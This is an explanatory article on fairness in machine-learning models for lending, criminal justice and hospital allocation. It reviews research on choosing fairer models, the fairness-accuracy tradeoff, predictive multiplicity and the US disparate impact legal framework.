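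Sometimes developers have nothing to base a guess on, so they choose a model by overall accuracy instead. Researchers have studied this mainly with image and text benchmarks, where the aim is high worst-group accuracy. *Change is Hard* (2023) cites earlier work in which choosing models by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 20%.

Special training methods don't remove the problem. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) compared several, some of which don't need group labels for training. All of them needed group labels in the validation data to choose hyperparameters, and all did worse when hyperparameters were chosen by average accuracy instead. With group labels in the validation data, giving the outcome classes equal weight in training beat JTT, a specialised method, by 2.1 points on average. Collecting group labels for a validation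 sample may therefore help more than adopting a more complicated training method.

If even that is impossible, *Change is Hard* uses worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever outcome the model predicts least well. This works for the lender's Models 1 and 2, which tie on overall accuracy. Model 1 is correct for 86% of the people who would repay and 94% of those who wouldn't, while Model 2 is correct for 90% of each. Model 2 therefore has the higher worst-class accuracy. It is also much better for group B, so choosing by this measure helps that group without using data on who belongs to it.

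Worst-class accuracy works here because most of Model 1's mistakes about group B are of one kind, refusals of good payers. It can't reveal low accuracy for a group whose mistakes are evenly divided between the outcomes. If Model 1 had made 30 mistakes of each kind in group B and 20 of each in group A, it would be 90% accurate on both outcomes and tie with Model 2, even though its accuracy for group B would still be only 70%.

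A company with no group labels also can't check whether its substitute for them worked. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) compares methods on four datasets with and without group labels in the validation data, but in both cases it uses the true group labels to calculate worst-group accuracy on the test data.

### When the population changes

A gap measured accurately on good data can still change after deployment, because the model is used on different people. Black and colleagues trained models to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women in one place, then tested them in another. The mortgage models were trained on data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and tested on a more rural part of the region. The income models were trained on data from California and tested on data from Tennessee. Gaps are in percentage points.

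| Model type | Suffolk County | More rural area | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 | 30.6 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 11.5 |

The gap widened in all eight cases, and the fairest model in the original place was never the fairest in the new one. Accuracy did not reliably fall when the gap widened. In the mortgage data, accuracy rose for every type of model, and for logistic regression it went from 82% to 92% while the gap more than tripled.

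Some of these changes may be noise. The published accuracies for Suffolk County are consistent with a test set of only 127 people, so the difference of a tenth of a point between random forests and support vector machines there is not meaningful. The income results are more reliable because they use more test records, about 9,800 from California and 3,400 from Tennessee. The two largest increases, of 6 and 8 points, are too big to be due to chance.

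Black and colleagues cite a larger study of US census data by Ding and colleagues, who found that accuracy and fairness could improve or worsen when a model trained in one state made predictions in another.

Whether a model chosen for fairness stays fair on new data can also depend on the fairness measure. If a local recession lowered group B's base rate to 30%, Model 2 could still have equal error rates across groups but show the 16-point gap in selection rates calculated earlier. If the recession also changed which features predict repayment, the error rates could become unequal too.

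Decisions can change the population. A default lowers a borrower's credit score and a repaid loan raises it, so today's approvals affect who qualifies next year. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates this kind of lending, with outcomes missing for rejected applicants. Its method is designed for the worst case within a plausible range of outcomes for those applicants. After 400 rounds, the range for rejected applicants' average chance of a good outcome was about 16% to 24%. In health care, Black and colleagues point to research on systems meant to reduce hospital admissions. If such a system works, its patients no longer resemble those in its training data, which can make it unfair.

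Researchers have developed training methods that aim to keep gaps between groups small across different populations, but Black and colleagues list practical obstacles. Some methods need a complete causal model of the data, others need data from the new population, and some lose a lot of accuracy by guarding against changes that may never happen. A company can at least keep measuring the gaps after deployment. Selection rates by group are available as soon as the model starts making decisions, provided the company knows or can estimate people's groups. Error rates for a lending model take longer to measure, because a loan can take years to repay.

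## Does lowering disparity cost accuracy, and when do other methods work better?

Developers can usually narrow the gap between groups a little without losing accuracy, and narrow it further with a small loss. Some researchers have found that even large reductions in the gap sacrifice almost no accuracy, while sceptics in the lending industry doubt that the reductions possible with little or no loss are real or big enough to matter. Other results fall in between, such as Cruz and colleagues' fraud study, where fairness-aware tuning lowered performance by 6%.

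### Experiments that found little or no cost

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, built models for four programmes that can't help everyone in need. One was for a Kansas county that wanted to offer mental health support to the 500 people most at risk of returning to jail. The others ranked apartment buildings for safety inspections in San Jose, students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and school projects likely to miss their target on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose. The researchers measured performance by precision. For fairness, they compared true positive rates between groups, because the main harm in these programmes is overlooking someone who needs help.

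With one cutoff for everyone, the Kansas model found at-risk white people about 50% more often than at-risk non-white people, and the disparity among Salvadoran students was as high as 250%. The researchers then set a separate cutoff for each group, using data from one period, and tested the cutoffs on a later period. The disparities fell substantially, while precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme, which in Kansas is five of the 500 places.

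Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021), in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, looked for ways to improve fairness without losing accuracy. For each of four datasets, they trained 96 ordinary neural networks and kept the most accurate. They then trained 960 networks with adversarial debiasing, in which a second network predicts people's group from the first network's predictions, and training penalises the first network when the second is accurate. From these they kept the fairest network that was at least as accurate as the ordinary one on validation data. They also ran a search that needed less computation, in which they kept the ordinary network's hyperparameters, varied only the strength of the debiasing, and allowed a small loss of accuracy.

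The table gives accuracy on test data, followed by the selection rate gap in percentage points.

| Dataset and groups | Ordinary network | Full search | Cheaper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, white and non-white | 68.8%, 14.5 | 69.4%, 2.6 | 68.8%, 4.5 |
| COMPAS, men and women | 68.8%, 23.4 | 69.4%, 14.3 | 68.8%, 13.8 |
| Adult, men and women | 85.4%, 18.4 | 85.6%, 14.9 | 85.2%, 12.0 |
| Bank marketing, type of job | 89.7%, 1.7 | 89.7%, 1.1 | 89.7%, 1.4 |
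| Heritage Health, over-65s and others | 86.0%, 39.7 | 86.4%, 38.9 | 85.5%, 30.8 |

On COMPAS, the gap between white and non-white people almost disappeared with no loss of accuracy. On the health data, the gap was nearly 40 points and could be narrowed by less than one point without losing accuracy, but a network that gave up half a point of accuracy narrowed it by nine points.

The small rises in accuracy are less impressive than they look. On COMPAS, a rise of 0.6 percentage points means about nine more people classified correctly in a test set of about 1,440, and the researchers had ten times as many debiased networks to choose from as ordinary ones.

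### Why lenders are doubtful

Hays and colleagues cite Richard Pace, who writes about AI in lending, as a leading sceptic. In the title of one post, he asks whether models can really be made fairer with little loss of accuracy. According to Hays and colleagues, sceptics question whether searching for fairer models can reduce disparities meaningfully, and worry that the search has no natural end.

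Lenders publish few figures that could settle the matter. In *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, Upstart, which sells AI lending software, reports that hyperparameter tuning improved fairness only marginally and was too slow and costly for frequent use. The article gives no numbers for this finding and promotes the method Upstart now uses. Perrone and colleagues found that tuning compared favourably with specialised methods, but they tested it on public data. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* reports that the question of a tradeoff also came up when the law firm Relman Colfax monitored Upstart's fair lending work from 2020 through 2024.

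Some researchers are more optimistic. Samad and colleagues, three of whom work at the National Fair Housing Alliance's Responsible AI Lab, report that fairness-aware training on mortgage data lowered racial disparities in approvals by 13% without reducing accuracy. The research organisation FinRegLab (2023) also concluded that machine learning could make credit decisions fairer by giving lenders better tools for reducing disparities.

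Part of the disagreement may come from the amount of data each side has. Suppose two models make different predictions for a tenth of the people in a test set. With 1,440 people, the difference in their accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so a real loss of one point could easily go unnoticed. With a million people, the margin is about 0.06 points. A large lender can therefore detect losses in accuracy that would be too small to detect on a small public dataset.

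Accuracy also doesn't measure how much a model's mistakes cost. Suppose a lender loses $5,000 on a default and earns $500 on a good loan. In the earlier list of five models, moving from M1 to M2 adds two mistakes per 1,000 applicants. These cost the lender $1,000 if both are refusals of applicants who would have repaid, but $10,000 if both are loans that default.

Recent interviews suggest that many lenders accept almost no loss in predictive performance. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) spoke to 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. One vendor described modellers who would reject an alternative model for scoring 0.49, rather than the original's 0.50, on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. Another had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. A few participants, however, described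 firms that train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those within 1–2% of the best performance.

The vendor who described the 0.50 standard also thought it inconsistent. Lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet the standard rules out a fairer model for a much smaller loss. The objection is reasonable, but a lender could reply that it would rather not start with a loss and then add the usual decline.

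### What the cost depends on

A poorly fitted starting model leaves more room to lower disparity without losing accuracy. Islam and colleagues found that ordinary networks overfitted COMPAS more than the other datasets. The fairness penalty reduced this overfitting, which improved both accuracy and fairness. The earlier theoretical results describe how good a model has to be before lowering disparity unavoidably reduces accuracy.

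Whether lowering disparity reduces accuracy also depends on the fairness measure. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised true positive rates, which a perfect model would also do. But when base rates differ, equalising selection rates must reduce the accuracy of a highly accurate model, as explained earlier.

Rodolfa and colleagues also suggest that accuracy fell little because their programmes had few places. The cutoff then falls high in the ranking, where many people on both sides of it need help, and small changes to the cutoffs are enough to even out the rates. They expect larger losses of accuracy when resources are less limited, or when the available information predicts need less well for one group. Resources are less limited in mortgage lending. Lenders refused only 6.5% of the two million applications from 2018 that Tenev (2024) analysed in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*. The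 results from Kansas and San Jose may therefore be a poor guide to mortgages.

A measured loss of accuracy can also come from biased records. Tenev added simulated bias against Hispanic and Latino applicants to those mortgage decisions and trained a model on the result. The model reproduced the bias even though it had no information on ethnicity. A developer who tests such a model against the same records will count its biased decisions as correct. Suppose loan officers wrongly refused 20 of 1,000 past applicants and decided the other 980 cases correctly. A model that decided all 1,000 correctly would be only 98% accurate when tested against those records.

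Tenev found that debiasing could recover some of the original decisions, but the results depended on whether the bias worked through a proxy, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. The argument is weaker for models that predict repayment, because a missed payment doesn't depend on a loan officer's opinion.

### Alternatives to choosing among ordinary models

Developers who want a smaller gap than selection can provide have three main alternatives.

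| Method | Where it needs group data | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among ordinary models | Validation | Can only choose from models that ordinary training produces |
| Training under a fairness constraint | Training and validation | Results vary more between runs |
| Exact search | Training and validation | Practical only for simple models |
| Separate thresholds for each group | Validation and every decision | May be unlawful or impossible to apply |

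Many lenders use none of these three. In Black and colleagues' interviews, most participants who discussed reducing disparity relied mainly on drop-one analysis, which removes one input feature at a time and retrains the model. One engineer said this method no longer works, and Upstart reports that removing variables lowered accuracy without making its models meaningfully fairer.

### Training under a fairness constraint

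Ordinary training minimises the average loss *L*, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Fairness-aware training can add a penalty for unfairness *F*:

$$\min\ \ L+\lambda F$$

With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. A larger λ gives fairness more weight. Training can instead minimise *L* while keeping *F* below a limit, which gives roughly the same result as a suitable λ would.

The main advantage of training with a fairness penalty is that it searches for fairer models directly, while selection relies on ordinary retraining to produce one by chance. The developer still has to tune the model. In Islam and colleagues' experiments, many debiased networks matched the ordinary network's accuracy on COMPAS validation data when the search covered all the hyperparameters. When it varied only λ, one network on COMPAS improved most of the fairness measures without losing accuracy, and none did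 on Adult or the bank data. The settings that suit an ordinary model often don't suit a debiased one, so a developer who adds a penalty without retuning the other settings may overestimate how much accuracy a fairer model has to lose.

Hays and colleagues compared ordinary and constrained training on a much larger scale, using the Fairlearn package with a 20-point limit on the selection rate gap. The table shows the average gap without and with the constraint.

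| Method | Income | Employment | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.8 → 10.0 | 7.3 → 6.9 | 30.0 → 24.1 |
| Random forest | 6.0 → 6.6 | 3.2 → 2.9 | 19.2 → 16.4 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 10.9 → 9.6 | 6.3 → 4.0 | 19.4 → 17.7 |

Average accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points in any combination, and rose about as often as it fell. The constraint made the most difference on the mortgage data, where the gaps without it were near or above the limit. Logistic regression still exceeded the limit there on average, probably because the researchers fitted each model to a small sample but measured its gap on the whole dataset.

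The constrained models also varied more between runs, which makes it worthwhile to select among them. For logistic regression on the mortgage data, the standard deviation of the gap rose from 2.1 to 5.8 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the smallest gap among ten models would be about 27 points with ordinary training and 15 points with the constraint. A developer would gain less than these figures imply, because they come from mixed pools. But the calculation suggests that constrained training followed by selection can do better than either alone.

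Relying on a single constrained model is risky because of the same variation. On the same assumption, about 15% of constrained models would have a larger gap than the average ordinary model. The stopping rule described earlier is also less reliable for constrained models. In Hays and colleagues' simulations, its bound failed in 15% to 27% of searches on the income data and 40% to 48% on the employment data, while the target was 5%. Retraining brought smaller gains when the researchers set a stricter limit of 5 points.

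Constrained training and Tenev's methods both use group data to build the model, but the finished model doesn't need an applicant's group as an input. One of Tenev's methods trains a model with ethnicity included, then computes its decision for each applicant as if they belonged to each group in turn. If any of those decisions is an approval, the final model approves the application. Two applicants with the same finances therefore get the same decision whatever their ethnicity.

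### Exact search

For simple models, a computer can search every possible version instead of a sample. A linear rule, for example, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and approves anyone whose total is above zero. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* searches for the fairest such rule with mixed-integer linear programming, which handles problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. If *w* stands for the weights and fairness means a small selection rate gap, the problem is

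$$\min_w\ |q_A(w)-q_B(w)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{accuracy}(w)\ge \text{accuracy of the current model}$$

The program has one variable per person, which is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. It fixes some of these decisions and calculates the smallest gap that the remaining ones could allow. If that gap is no smaller than the gap of the best rule found so far, the program can skip every combination with those fixed decisions. If the search finishes, it finds the smallest gap that any linear rule can achieve on those records without losing accuracy.

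Hays and colleagues, citing Gillis and colleagues, note that it may be possible to find the *least* discriminatory alternative for some simpler methods. A lender that uses a linear scorecard could then show that no other linear scorecard would have been fairer on its data, which retraining can't show.

The certainty doesn't extend to other types of model or to new applicants. A search of linear rules can't show whether boosted trees would have given a smaller gap, and the best rule may fit chance patterns in the records. Computing time can also grow exponentially with the number of people in the data, which makes the method hard to use for a large lender.

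### Separate thresholds for each group

The last method keeps the most accurate model and changes only its cutoffs. Suppose a programme has 100 places, and 100 people in group A and 50 in group B need help. With one cutoff for both groups, 80 places go to group A, 40 of them to people in need, and 20 go to group B, 10 of them to people in need. The true positive rate is 40% for group A and 20% for group B, and precision is 50% for both.

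If 16 places move from group A to group B, eight people who need help might lose a place and six might gain one. The programme would then reach 32 people who need help in group A and 16 in group B. Both rates would be 32%, and precision would fall only to 48%. The drop is small because people just above one group's cutoff and just below the other's are about equally likely to need help.

Rodolfa and colleagues' results directly challenge fairness-aware selection. In their first experiment in Kansas, every ordinary model had a significant disparity, so they concluded that measuring disparities during model selection would not be enough. Whether they chose the model before or after adjusting the thresholds also made no practical difference. A developer who can set separate thresholds for each group could therefore tune for accuracy alone and deal with the disparity afterward. This agrees with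 the earlier calculation that, for selection rates, the fairest model within a given tolerance is equivalent to separate thresholds on the best available scores.

More complicated versions don't necessarily help. The researchers also chose the best-performing model for each group separately and combined their selections. This reduced disparities less reliably for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Kansas data, probably because some models looked better on such a small group than they really were. When the researchers resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%, the combined version became competitive with a single model.

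Defenders of selection can reply that separate thresholds require the developer to know each person's group at every decision. This raises few difficulties in three of the four programmes, which grouped neighbourhoods by income, schools by poverty level and students by age for their grade. In lending, an applicant's race is much harder to establish. Many of the people whom Black and colleagues interviewed said that lenders normally estimate it from surnames and addresses. Lenders using these estimates would apply the wrong group's threshold to some applicants.

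Many lenders also believe that antidiscrimination law bars them from using race anywhere in building a model, which would rule out constrained training as well. Black and colleagues describe this as a perceived tension in the law and don't try to resolve it. Such firms can adopt selection more easily, because a separate compliance team can measure the disparities without showing group data to the modellers. But the same caution can restrict a fairness-aware hyperparameter search, which might need hundreds of disparity checks. One lender lets its modellers check disparity with an automatic tool but limits the number of checks, because it fears that someone who ran the tool 150 times could infer the demographic data.

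### Estimating the frontier from small models

Whichever method a developer uses, it helps to know how much improvement is possible before starting a search. For a large model, directly mapping the frontier between accuracy and disparity can take more compute than finding a single fairer alternative.

Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose estimating the frontier from small models instead. They derive a scaling law, a formula for how the frontier moves as models get larger and train on more data. They measure performance by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, and fairness by the selection rate gap. The user needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the large model's size and training data size. The user can fit the formula for a given computing budget by training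 as few as seven small models, then extrapolate the curve to the large model's size.

Suppose a hiring model has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 12 points, and the curve for models of its size reaches the same loss at a gap of 5 points. That suggests a similar model could narrow the gap by 7 points without increasing its loss. The formula gives an upper bound on the lowest achievable loss at each gap, so if it is right, a model above the curve can be improved. A model on or below the curve might still have a fairer alternative.

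The derivation relies on assumptions about how the data are generated and about a kind of symmetry in the best models. Cen and colleagues found that the scaling law still worked in simulations that broke these assumptions, but they tested it only on synthetic data. Those tests can't show how well seven small models predict the frontier for a large system that screens real applicants. The method also estimates only whether a fairer model exists, so if the estimate is encouraging, a developer still has to find that model.

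## What happens to individuals when a different model is chosen?

When a fairer model with the same accuracy replaces another, some people are refused loans they would otherwise have received. If the lender replaces Model 1 with Model 2, at least 80 of its 1,000 applicants get a different decision. Forty creditworthy applicants in group B and 20 applicants in group A who won't repay gain a loan, while 20 creditworthy applicants in group A are refused one. These figures assume that the models make as many of the same mistakes as possible. If they have no mistakes in common, 200 decisions change, and 80 people, 50 of them creditworthy, are refused a loan that Model 1 would have given them.

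### Measuring disagreement

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two measures of how much near-equal models disagree. Both compare a baseline model *h*₀ with the other models in its Rashomon set *S*, for a tolerance ε. **Ambiguity** is the share of people whom at least one model in *S* would decide differently from the baseline. **Discrepancy** is the largest share of decisions that could change if the developer switched to a single model in *S*. For *n* people,

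$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{h\in S}\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)],\qquad \text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in S}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)]$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree.

Cooper and colleagues use **self-consistency**, the chance that two models from the same training procedure agree about a given person. If *B* models vote, *B*₁ for yes and *B*₀ for no, it is

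$$SC=1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

A value of 1 means all the models agree. With many models, a value near 0.5 means the decision is close to a coin flip.

Marx and colleagues give an example of 100 people described by two yes/no features. The correct answer is yes for people who have exactly one of the features.

| Features | People | True answer | Model a | Model b | Model c | Model d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
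| Neither | 25 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Second only | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| First only | 25 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | 25 | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Every model is 75% accurate, which is the best a linear rule can do on these data. Any two models disagree about 50 of the 100 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Whichever model is the baseline, at least one other model disagrees with it about each person, so ambiguity is 100%. The models split three to one on each person, which gives a self-consistency of 1 − 6/12 = 0.5.

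Two models can disagree about someone only if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy can't exceed ε plus twice the baseline's error rate. The four models reach that limit, and so do the lender's two models if they have no mistakes in common. More accurate models can therefore disagree about a smaller share of people.

### How many people are affected?

Marx and colleagues measured disagreement among linear models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best, using eight US datasets about reoffending and failure to appear in court. Depending on the dataset, between 4% and 53% of people received a different prediction from at least one of these models than from the best one (ambiguity). On COMPAS, ambiguity was 44%, and switching to a single other model changed up to 17% of predictions (discrepancy). These are worst cases, because the researchers used a solver that searches for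 models that disagree. When they instead trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different regularisation, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. A developer who compares only ordinary tuning runs can therefore badly underestimate how many people a different model could affect.

However, even ordinary retraining can produce a lot of disagreement between models. Cooper and colleagues retrained random forests on resampled COMPAS data and found that for about half of the people in the test data, no more than roughly 82% of the models gave the same prediction (a self-consistency below 0.7). For nearly a quarter, the models were almost evenly split.

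Singh and Castillo's June 2026 study, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much more agreement. They worked on RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Using data on 17,542 releases, they built simple scoring models that predict who will return to prison for a new crime within five years. They searched for models whose error rates differed little by age, sex and nationality, while keeping balanced error (the average of the error rates for people who do and don't reoffend) within a point of the starting model's. Ten searches produced 78 models.

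On 1,881 people released in 2019, two randomly chosen models agreed 91% of the time. Singh and Castillo prove how low this figure could have been. For a large set of models with an average error rate *e*, the lowest possible agreement is about

$$1-2e(1-e)$$

If two models each had an error rate of 35%, roughly that of the study's ordinary scoring models, and their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 55% of people. The 78 models agreed far more often because they mostly made the same mistakes, even though they gave very different weights to the features. Still, for about 30% of people, at least one model disagreed with the rest. An exact search like the one on COMPAS might find more such people, but Singh and Castillo leave this to future work.

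Models sometimes disagree more about one group than another, but which group varies. For predictions of violent reoffending on COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. Cooper and colleagues found no racial difference in self-consistency on COMPAS, and on Adult, an older income dataset, they found more disagreement about men. The COMPAS results don't directly conflict, because Marx and colleagues counted everyone whose prediction could be changed by some linear model of nearly equal accuracy, while Cooper and colleagues measured how often retrained random forests disagreed.

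*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) measures the range of risk scores that models with almost equal performance give the same person. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) cites it as showing that scores vary most near the decision threshold and that this variation disproportionately affects minority groups.

### When a person makes the final decision

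A different score may not change the outcome if a person makes the final decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), using 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They trained two similarly accurate models to predict admission, then showed admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 from one of the models, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants.

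Among those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also found no clear effect for underrepresented minorities or first-generation students.

The experiment rules out average effects larger than about one percentage point. But even a one-point effect would be substantial, because the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so one point would be a quarter of an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cutoff, so the result is weak evidence about a lender whose model approves or refuses people automatically.

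### Is the choice of model arbitrary?

A lender can tell a refused applicant which features led its model to refuse her, but if an equally accurate model would have approved her, those features don't fully explain the refusal. Marx and colleagues note that explanations from two such models could contradict each other. Haghighat and colleagues quote Black, Raghavan and Barocas, who in 2022 called this problem a "crisis of justifiability".

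The lender has to use some model, so the 20 creditworthy applicants who lose under Model 2 have no special claim to Model 1's decisions. Keeping Model 1 is also a choice, and it means refusing 40 more creditworthy people in group B. *Allocation Multiplicity* adopts Creel and Hellman's view that a model is arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes. On that view, no near-optimal model is arbitrary, though using one may still be unfair for other reasons, such as when many companies rely on the same model and all refuse the same person. Although the lender must choose a model, it doesn't have to let that model alone decide every close case.

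A lender that chose Model 2 for its smaller gap can give an applicant a better answer than one that chose it by random seed. It can tell her that Model 2 wrongly refuses 50 creditworthy people instead of 70, and does so at the same rate in both groups. This justifies the policy to her even if she loses by it, although she may still disagree.

Fairness often doesn't single out one model, though. On COMPAS, Marx and colleagues tried to break ties by choosing the model with the smallest accuracy gap between African-Americans and others, but 102 models were within one percentage point of the smallest gap. Long, Hsu and colleagues show in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) that methods tuned only for accuracy and group fairness can even increase disagreement between models about individuals. The agreement among Singh and Castillo's models shows that this doesn't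 always happen. A developer can check by measuring disagreement among the fairest candidates before choosing one.

### Can combining models remove the disagreement?

Averaging many models makes a decision depend less on any one of them. But Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that small ensembles can still produce different decisions for people near the threshold. An average can also be harder to explain than a single scoring model, which matters when justifying a decision to the person affected.

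Haghighat and colleagues go further and edit the models' predictions until they agree. For each of four datasets, they kept the 25 best models from five families and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Their main method works as follows:

1. Find the two models that disagree most on the validation data.
2. Take the cases where one model's prediction is clearly higher than the other's, and identify which model is less accurate on them.
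3. Shift that model's predictions towards the true outcomes and the average of all the models, but only if this improves its accuracy on those cases.
4. Apply the same shift to new people about whom the two models disagree in the same direction, then repeat with other pairs.

The researchers counted two models as disagreeing about a person if their predicted probabilities differed by more than 0.05. The method cut the disagreement rate by 91% to almost 100%, depending on the dataset. Its accuracy was 0.7% lower than that of simple averaging on COMPAS and 0.3% to 2.6% higher on the other datasets.

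This shows that models can be made to agree without losing much accuracy, but another team starting with 25 different models might still reach different decisions. The paper doesn't report results by demographic group. Once the models agree, a developer can no longer reduce disparity between groups by choosing among them, so it would make sense to measure that disparity before and after reconciling them.

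Cooper and colleagues take a more cautious approach, combining models but withholding a decision when self-consistency is too low. They report that this improves accuracy, but someone still has to decide the remaining cases. With individual random forests on COMPAS, a self-consistency cutoff of 0.7 would leave about half of the people undecided. If models disagree more often about one group, its members will also face more of the delays and errors that come with human review. Abstaining also can't catch mistakes that all the models share. Banerjee and colleagues found that ensembles let fewer wrong predictions go unreviewed than single models did, but sent moderately more cases to people.

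Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models, so that doubt counts in the prisoner's favour. The table shows results on the 2019 releases. Balanced accuracy is 100% minus the balanced error.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
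| Ordinary scoring model | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Compared with the ordinary scoring model, the lowest-score rule wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people and missed about 75 more who reoffended. It also had higher balanced accuracy than averaging the models or picking one at random for each person.

However, the rule's balanced accuracy is only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary model's, so it mostly replaces one kind of mistake with the other. It may also be correcting a flaw in the training data, where about 55% of people reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data. A higher threshold on a single model might have had much the same effect. The rule also adds a new arbitrary choice, the number of models, which matters because adding a model can only lower people's scores.

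### When places are limited

The lowest-score rule works because a prison can classify any number of people as low risk. A hospital with 100 places can't admit everyone whom some model ranks in the top 100. *Allocation Multiplicity* therefore looks at which sets of people could receive the places. If *n*′ of *n* candidates qualify and a model fills *k* places with *k*′ qualified people, the number of equally good selections is

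$$\binom{n'}{k'}\binom{n-n'}{k-k'}$$

With ten candidates, six of them qualified, and five places, there are 15 × 4 = 60 ways to select four qualified people and one unqualified person.

Near-equal models may produce very few different selections of people, because different scores can still put the same people at the top. In one setting of the paper's hospital simulation, with places for a quarter of the patients, changing the order of the training data produced 959 models but only 75 different selections. In the same setting, 10% to 30% of qualified patients got no place under any model, depending on how the researchers generated the models. Across the simulations, two selections made by models typically agreed on about 95% of patients, compared with about 75% for two random selections of equal quality.

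Model multiplicity therefore offers less choice here than the number of models suggests, but no hospital could choose freely among all the equally good selections anyway.

The paper also tests a partial lottery, in which the highest-ranked patients get three-quarters of the places and a weighted draw among the next-ranked patients fills the rest. When there were places for half of the patients, two draws gave the same result for 89% of patients, compared with 94% to 99% for the models. The share of places going to qualified patients fell by up to two percentage points. When there were places for only a quarter, the lottery had no consistent advantage over the most varied sets of models.

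A lottery gives patients near the cutoff a real chance and is easier to defend to them than a fixed ranking that depends on the order of the training data. But Singh and Castillo cite research in which people often viewed randomisation unfavourably.

### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

When the number of approvals isn't limited, a developer can close a gap between groups by levelling down, which makes one group worse off without helping anyone. Under Model 1, the true positive rate is 95% for group A and 50% for group B. If the lender refused another 180 creditworthy applicants from group A, both rates would be 50%, but nobody in group B would gain a loan.

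A minimum accuracy would rule out this extreme case, because overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 72%. But if the minimum allowed accuracy to fall by one percentage point, the lender could still refuse ten more creditworthy people in group A and report a gap of 42.5 points instead of 45. This can also happen unintentionally, as it did when Tan and colleagues added an L1 penalty to a bird classifier.

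A selection rule can prevent this by counting a smaller gap as an improvement only if the worse-off group's results improve. The model with ten extra refusals fails this test because group B's true positive rate stays at 50%. Model 2 passes because it raises that rate to 90%. Choosing the model with the highest true positive rate for its worse-off group has a similar effect, but it doesn't account for the other group's losses, so the lender should also limit those. Under Model 2, group A's rate falls by five points, and the lender has to decide whether that is acceptable.

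With limited places, the lender or hospital can't promise that nobody will lose, but it can check who gains. *Allocation Multiplicity* uses the ratio of Black to White patients' chronic illnesses, which a hospital could improve by admitting the least ill Black patients and the most ill White patients. The sickest Black patients would then have no place. The hospital could detect this by counting how many of the sickest patients in each group get a place.

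## Does the law require a search for a less discriminatory model?

No US federal statute expressly requires companies to search for a less discriminatory model. But in employment and housing, a company that hasn't searched can lose a discrimination case if the person suing it finds such a model. For credit cards, car loans and other lending outside housing, federal regulators stopped recognising such cases in 2026, though the courts may disagree.

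### The three steps of a case

US discrimination law covers disparate treatment, which usually means intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. The Supreme Court first allowed disparate impact claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power's education and test requirements had kept a disproportionate number of Black workers out of its better jobs.

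A case has three steps. Suppose a rejected applicant from group B sues the lender over Model 1.

1. **The applicant shows a disparity.** Model 1 approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B.
2. **The lender justifies the model.** It might show that Model 1 predicts default well enough to meet a legitimate business need.
3. **The applicant offers an alternative.** Model 2 is just as accurate and approves 50% of each group, so the lender can lose even though it justified Model 1. In employment cases, the applicant must also show that the company refused to adopt the alternative.

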